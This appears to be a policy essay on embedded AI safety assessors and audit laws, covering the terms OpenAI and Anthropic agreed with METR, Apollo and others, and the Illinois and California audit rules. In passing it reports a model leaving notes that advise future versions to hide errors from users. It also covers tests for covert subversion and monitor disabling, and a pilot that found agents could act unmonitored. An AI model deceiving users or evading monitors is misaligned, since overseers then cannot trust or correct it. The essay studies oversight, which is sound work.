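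Evaluators had reason to insist on control of their findings. METR conducted its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In June 2026, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The pledges did not immediately change the companies' negotiating position. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. If that ban covered whole organisations, it would be damaging, because few are qualified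 to do this work and one that evaluates several companies can compare them.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted the right to approve some evaluators' reports. OpenAI's reply does not specify how much it could remove.

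Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

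A gradual approach is reasonable when a company doesn't yet know an evaluator, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to please the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

### What each assessor agreed to

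On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and METR had tested its models before. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. OpenAI promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Much of the detail comes from the companies' announcements, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's control over whom assessors can meet, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays a report by TechCrunch. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds details of the redaction terms for METR's work at Anthropic.

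| Developer and assessor | Question | Access and duration | Staff and interviewees | Payment | Publication and redaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Faculty (Accenture) | Model capabilities, resistance to attack, and whether models behave as intended | Unsettled when announced in September | Not reported | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's rights | Reuters; Tom's Guide |
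| Anthropic: METR | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; end date not reported | Six METR staff; Anthropic encourages employees to share information | None | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Reuters; UA.News |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records; four months | Six Apollo staff; OpenAI selects interviewees, and Apollo may suggest some | Not reported | Two reports; redaction of confidential information | thezvi; UA.News |
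| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training and test transcripts, monitoring records; duration not reported | Not reported | None | Publication after redaction of confidential information | thezvi; Mother Jones |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; six weeks | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Not reported | No public results on internal-only models | thezvi; Mother Jones |
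| OpenAI: Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems; duration not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | thezvi; Mother Jones |

METR has the most financial independence. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies provide free access and tokens. It can afford this because it has other funders. In August 2026, its *Updates* page reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

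Faculty is much less independent. Its owner, Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the assessment directly. This arrangement seems to conflict with the open letter's condition on other commercial ties. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But an unfavourable report could put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk.

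Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much about them. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests some independence, but a company OpenAI has considered buying is still an awkward choice of critic.

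### Apollo's terms in detail

Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI had already found behavior close to subversion. While it was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News.

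Three of the claims say that something didn't happen or doesn't exist, so failing to find it is only as persuasive as the search was thorough. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If a model outside that selection had disabled its monitor in June, Apollo could correctly report finding no attempts in the records it examined, and the third claim would still be false. Apollo says its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, which should help readers avoid treating a limited search as proof of the whole claim.

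OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo found that a scoring rule used in training had rewarded models for hiding failed work. OpenAI might ask Apollo to remove the rule, the name of the training run and the number of cases. Apollo could still report that training had encouraged subversion and explain how the redactions limited what readers could check, though readers would have to trust Apollo on the finding itself.

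This rule is harder to apply when the unfavourable fact is itself a secret. A description of a gap in OpenAI's monitoring would embarrass the company and could also help an attacker, so OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to withhold it whatever its real motive. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly avoids arguments about motive by naming categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture. An assessor can more easily check whether a sentence reveals a model's architecture than whether it embarrasses the company.

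A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week in August, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it couldn't access those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

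The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong and gossip shouldn't be published as a finding. OpenAI may also have innocent reasons to refuse. California sued it on the day it announced the agreements, and its lawyers may not want to make any formal statement that a prosecutor could use.

Readers can therefore infer more from a refusal if OpenAI rarely refuses harmless requests. Suppose 10% of Apollo's requests concern damaging facts, and OpenAI refuses 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Then about 31% of refusals would concern damaging facts. If caution led OpenAI to refuse 70% of the harmless requests as well, the share would fall to about 11%, barely above the 10% among all requests. Apollo should publish the total number of requests and refusals so that readers can judge how unusual a refusal is.

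Apollo can also speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee with a complaint about a manager might not want the company to know about the conversation.

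Recent dismissals may add to that reluctance. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees have reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo.

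### What METR proposed and what OpenAI accepted

METR set out more ambitious terms in October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any redactions and limits on access. It proposed an alignment assessment that would broadly survey misalignment and the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include training code and the company's simulation tools. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example.

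The alignment assessment that OpenAI accepted covers its largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It may look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but they have not settled its scope.

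Even with this limited assessment, METR could answer questions that were off limits in August, when the investigators couldn't examine how training had affected the agents' behaviour. The largest run is a sensible place to start, since it may shape the company's most capable models. But METR can't infer from one run that the others are free of the same problems, and it can't examine an unrelated incident just because it seems important.

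Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. An assessor with Slack access might find an engineer's warning about a test and the reply that overruled it.

Mowshowitz notes that none of the OpenAI assessments addresses whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the main purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices. An employee-like assessor at OpenAI could check, for instance, whether managers had approved an exception to a safety rule before a test began.

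### When the company picks its own examiner

The main objection is that a company can choose a friendly assessor, offer it a narrow question and not invite it back after an unwelcome answer. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly argued to Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access. Evidence from Gujarat's pollution auditors supports the concern. METR refuses payment, which removes one of the incentives that made those auditors lenient, but it still needs access that only the developers can give.

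Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose weak assessors. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the terms, calls all four assessors good picks, and METR and Apollo have both published unflattering results about OpenAI's models. The narrow questions and limited access are a more serious concern, because even the most independent assessor can't report on records it never sees.

OpenAI and Anthropic have secrets worth protecting, and an assessor's security can fail. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information. A developer can reasonably vet assessors, keep data on its premises and make assessors wait before joining a competitor. American law already bars some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work with the banks they supervised.

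These concerns justify limits on what information assessors can take out of the company more than limits on what they can ask inside it. OpenAI trusts Apollo's team with source code, training data and unreleased models, so a conversation with an engineer who isn't on the approved list seems unlikely to be much more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues point out that people can pass on practical know-how that no document contains, but a confidentiality agreement could cover that without giving OpenAI a say over every interview.

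OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a pilot, especially since no law required one. An earlier pilot produced useful results. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

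The defence is weaker as an answer to Altman's critics. Anthropic, which faces similar commercial pressures, had given METR close to employee-level access a month earlier. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI also presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which doesn't specify how assessors should work. If officials accept that a six-week review of selected tests meets those commitments, OpenAI will have less reason to agree to anything broader.

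### Clauses that would reveal a suppressed finding

In the July pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose redactions. Under those terms, if an assessor found that a monitor missed 40% of dangerous actions by internal agents and the developer removed that figure from the public report, readers might not know that anything was missing.

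Under Apollo's terms, the report could explain that a redaction limits readers' ability to assess the monitor. Readers wouldn't learn the figure, but they would know to be wary of any reassuring claims about the monitor. Under its terms with Anthropic, METR can also describe the type of information removed and dispute the company's reason for removing it. Readers could then distinguish a redaction the assessor accepts from one it thinks hides a problem.

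If every report must carry a standard statement about redactions, an assessor that can't honestly make it has to omit or change it, and readers can see that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, states that, except where noted, the developers redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Wijk and colleagues used nearly the same wording in August. The statement is stronger when the assessor has seen the full text. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR compared the public and unredacted versions and judged the redactions justified on balance.

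Assessors also need the right to report which evidence they requested but didn't receive, because a company can keep information out of a report by withholding it from the assessor instead of redacting it. METR has told Reuters that its Anthropic report will describe its scope, access and limitations. A list of refused requests, with the developer's reasons, would be more informative than a general statement that access was limited. Apollo's right to disclose a declined attestation is a useful equivalent for interviews.

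A company can also suppress a finding by delaying it. Apollo has promised two reports on stated subjects, so readers would eventually notice if one were missing, but they would notice a delay much sooner if there were a fixed publication date. Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could let developers withdraw before an assessor publishes. For readers, this would be the worst clause, unless the assessor could announce that the developer had withdrawn and at what stage.

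Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might never learn of a serious flaw in one of them. Transluce could give readers some warning by publishing how many models it tested and how many its report leaves out. If it tested eight and reported on five, readers would know that three results were missing, though not whether those results were bad.

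None of these clauses helps if the agreed questions don't cover the problem. An assessor would need the right to add questions during the work and to publish the answers on the same terms. METR has some of that freedom at OpenAI, but only within one training run.

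## What an audit opinion certifies

Embedded assessors mostly answer narrow questions, such as whether a training run taught a model to cheat. A statutory audit ends in a formal opinion on a company's conduct over a year, which readers can easily take to mean more than it does. Such an opinion could certify that the company followed its own safety policy, that it met the law's requirements, or that its systems are acceptably safe. Most people want to know whether the systems are safe, but in Illinois, the only state that will require frontier developers to hire auditors, the audits will cover only compliance with the law and the developers' own policies.

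### A safety policy that is easy to follow

Imagine a developer whose published policy has five rules:

1. Before each release, staff ask the model 200 questions about making pathogens. If it gets more than 80% right, the product must have a filter.
2. The filter must block 90% of a set of harmful requests that the company has written.
3. The head of safety approves each release in writing.
4. The chief executive may grant exceptions and must record the reasons.
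5. The safety team discusses the risks of internal use twice a year.

A new model scores 78%, the head of safety signs the form, and the company releases the model without a filter. An auditor who counts the answers again and finds the signature can correctly report that the company followed its policy. The auditor can also correctly report that the company obeyed the law if the law requires only that a developer publish and follow a policy explaining how it sets danger thresholds, reviews safeguards and manages internal risks.

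Neither finding shows that the model was safe to release without a filter. Staff gave the model one attempt at each question and no search tool, and it might score 88% for a user who gives it several attempts and a search tool. Even under the company's conditions, a score of 78% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the model's true ability could easily be above the threshold. Nobody has explained why the threshold is 80%. The twice-yearly discussion might last ten minutes, even if employees already use a more capable model with no filter.

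A more careful company could get a worse report. Suppose a competitor promises to filter every product and to have outsiders attack the filter every month, and then misses a month. Its auditor would have to report a deviation, while the first company's report would be clean. Illinois can also penalize a large developer for breaking its own policy. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review. Companies therefore have some reason to promise less.

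### What Illinois will require

SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the engrossed text, which precedes the final act, the yearly audits that begin in 2028 cover compliance with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so the auditor has to check compliance with both the law's requirements and the company's own rules.

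The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews, before releasing a model, whether its safeguards are adequate. An auditor can check that the review took place, but the bill doesn't require an opinion on whether the reviewers reached the right conclusion.

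The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The bill doesn't define "substantially", so auditors will have to decide whether one missing signature in twelve releases matters more than a filter that was off for a day.

The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible. This may be the most informative part. In the invented company, an auditor might find that the head of safety reports to the head of sales and has never refused a release. That wouldn't break any of the five rules, but it would help readers judge how much to rely on the signature.

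SB 315's rules on access, fees and financial ties resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but they entitle auditors to "materials" and don't mention staff interviews. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish the summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. As under SB 53, it must describe and justify any redactions. State officials may sometimes see no more than the public does. The engrossed text gives them the report on request but allows the same redactions, although another clause exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from the public records law. If officials can't see the redacted passages, they can't easily tell whether the developer removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

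### California's auditors

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. AB 1405 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a covered audit could check whether they do. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon probably wouldn't count as a covered audit, and the tester wouldn't need to register unless the test was part of a compliance audit.

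AB 1405, as published at CalMatters, requires auditors to report the audit's scope and results, the evidence for them and possible remedies for any deficiencies. Auditors must also list anything within the scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. If the invented company withheld its records on internal models, for example, the auditor would have to report that. But the act only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, so the public might never learn of the gap.

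The independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own work or having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An auditor can't assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final act bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their part in it ends.

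Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, which could greatly increase the supply of auditors. Their long experience checking approvals and records would help them determine whether the head of safety signed each release, but not whether 200 questions are a good test of a model's knowledge of pathogens.

SB 813 sets out a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The working groups that advise the state's Government Operations Agency on the credential's criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The bill's text on GovBuddy requires each IVO to report yearly on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance that affect its independence. It doesn't require the IVO to publish its findings about the companies it examines.

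The act also makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a recognised standard relevant in lawsuits. It doesn't say that the developer must have passed. A judge could presumably hear about the findings too, but a developer might hope to get some credit just for having had an audit.

The first versions of the bill would have given developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that offered civil immunity for harm from AI models certified by a private body. In the version summarised by CalMatters, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, though an injured person could try to rebut that presumption.

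A later version came closer to separating compliance from safety. According to a California Assembly analysis, a state commission would have written both minimum compliance standards, based on California's legal requirements, and advanced safety standards, for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum and reflected emerging best practices. Readers could then have told which kind of opinion a company had earned. Even the advanced standards would have been an imperfect guide to safety, because the best current practices may not be good enough if nobody yet knows how to keep powerful AI agents within their limits.

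Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and both standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change and argued that a separate state framework for IVOs was still premature. The final act instead requires the agency to consider existing standards. This avoids fixing standards in law while the science is immature, but for now certificates from different IVOs may mean quite different things.

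### The executive order and the panel's proposals

On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brings forward the agency's deadlines under both acts. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months early, according to Mondaq. The same article gives two different deadlines for the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* supports the December date. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029.

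The order also asked experts whether the law should go further. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the options included stationing IVOs inside frontier companies and having them verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that state law requires. The order did not require any of these measures.

The four experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, would change what a compliance opinion means. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. If the state required a filter on every model that outside testers could push above 80%, the invented company couldn't pass by running weak tests on its own model.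 Compliance would then be better evidence of safety, if the state had chosen a sensible test. The legislature would have to adopt the proposals first, and it doesn't return until 7 December.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how confident the auditor is in a finding. Brundage and colleagues grade this confidence using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A high level can accompany a finding that a company's safeguards are poor, or that the company faithfully followed a useless policy.

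| Level | Usual length | Access | What the auditor assumes about deception | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Takes the company's statements largely at face value | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
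| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company may be trying hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

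At the invented company, an AAL-1 auditor would probably check the record of the 78% score for obvious gaps. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the tests and check that the tested model was the one on sale. This auditor might discover that staff had run the test five times and reported only the lowest score. An AAL-3 audit would be more likely to uncover a stronger model the company had kept off the list, and an AAL-4 audit is meant to catch even a fairly small secret training run. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

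The lower levels also allow what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers wrongly apply the finding to the whole. The auditor may have examined only the safest of dozens of models. A company may also have a secure public product but poorly protected model weights, and anyone who stole them could run the model without any filter. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, for instance when a model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window is given tools and works unsupervised for hours.

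In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, with enough investment. Some of the embedded assessments that began in the autumn have features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and access to internal records, but most are much narrower than a company-wide audit.

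The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean, for example, companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best available. Cost is a weak objection for these companies. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, although the authors call their estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so might benefit from greater demand for audits.

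SB 315 doesn't specify a level. Its access rules would allow AAL-2 work, but a shorter and shallower audit might also satisfy the text. If Illinois required each opinion to state its level, readers could at least tell whether the auditor had checked the company's statements or simply accepted them.

### Finding enough auditors

Few people can audit a frontier developer, and many of them move between companies, government and research groups. The Carnegie report on California's law lists two writers and an adviser who have made such moves. One writer has since joined Anthropic, the other now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and the adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to find auditors with no past or likely future ties to the companies, though they don't suggest that the report is biased.

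Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several tiers and specialist endorsements, so a biosecurity group, for instance, could qualify for one part of an audit without mastering the rest. A lead auditor would combine the specialists' work and take responsibility for it. This seems more realistic than expecting every firm to have every skill. A strict entry test would at first reduce the supply of auditors further, which could raise prices and leave developers with one or two to choose from.

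### Who should choose and pay them

Changing who pays auditors would not by itself make them independent. METR refuses payment, yet its staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Auditors would also need assurance that they couldn't lose the next assignment over a critical report.

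The governor's panel recommends that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor at AAL-3 and above. The Gujarat trial suggests doing both. Officials may choose badly, however, or choose auditors who share the government's politics. A lottery among accredited auditors without conflicts of interest would reduce that risk, though with only three or four candidates the company could often guess which auditor it would get.

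The panel also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing programme. This would make audits more expensive without making auditors more independent. A levy on large developers to pay for the audits would address the conflict of interest more directly.

### Findings that go out of date

Suppose an Illinois audit covers 2028 and the developer receives the report at the end of March 2029. The developer could publish it at the end of April. If it releases a model every two months, two newer models that the report doesn't cover would already be on sale by then.

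Brundage and colleagues want auditors to withdraw outdated findings and to check more often the things that change faster. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and automated monitoring would detect changes such as a relaxed filter setting. Someone would still have to judge whether a detected change is dangerous. Automated monitoring also gives the auditor a permanent connection to the company's systems, which a hacker could exploit.

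An easy first step would be for auditors to attach conditions to their opinions. An auditor could write, for example, that a finding applied to a named version of the model with the filter on, and the developer would have to tell readers when either changed.

### Credit in court and penalties for bad audits

SB 813 gives developers a financial reason to have an audit, but perhaps not a thorough one. Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million on average in lawsuits over harm from its model, and an audit reduces this by 10%, or $2 million. If courts gave quick and thorough audits the same credit, a quick one for $400,000 would leave the developer $1.6 million better off and a thorough one for $1.5 million only $500,000, so it would buy the quick one. If courts reduced its expected losses by only 1% for a quick audit, the $200,000 saving wouldn't cover the fee.

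Courts can make this distinction because the act lets them decide how much weight to give an audit, which is much safer than the immunity in the original bill. They would need to know what the auditor examined, what it found and whether the developer fixed the problems. Removing the credit altogether would stop developers from using a weak audit as protection, but it would also give companies less reason to get voluntary audits, especially since a thorough one may produce evidence against them.

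Auditors also need a reason to be careful. Under AB 1405, California can remove an auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, and SB 813 requires the agency to develop procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The governor's panel wants auditors to need a licence that the state can revoke. Illinois's listed penalties, by contrast, apply to developers. Brundage and colleagues would model their "auditor of auditors" on the American body that oversees public-company auditors.

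Losing a licence would be a severe penalty, but regulators may hesitate to impose it if there are few auditors. A state with five auditors would lose a fifth of its capacity by removing one. Fines and public reprimands would be easier to use. Unlimited liability for negligence would probably drive out small nonprofits, which couldn't pay for even one large disaster. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. That could work for honest mistakes, but AI auditing has few established practices yet, and a careless auditor could escape liability by following a weak one.

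### Choices still open in California

Singer and colleagues, writing for Carnegie in November, list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California has to make at the start. This choice may be the most important one for auditors. An auditor can check almost nothing in a framework that only says the company will "test for biological risks," but much more if it states the number of attempts, the tools, the treatment of uncertain scores and the reason for the threshold. California could require these details from all developers, so that no company would put itself at a disadvantage by providing them.

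The state must also decide how to sort incident reports. Officials could order a new audit of the safeguards involved in a serious incident instead of waiting for the next yearly report. But SB 53's short incident form may not give them enough detail to tell a trivial error from a failed control.

Singer and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and prepare for models that can do AI research without people. Such models could make an audit obsolete within weeks. The governor's panel recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. An auditor could compare that figure with the company's own computing records and ask about any large gap, which might be the first sign of a model the auditor hadn't been told about.
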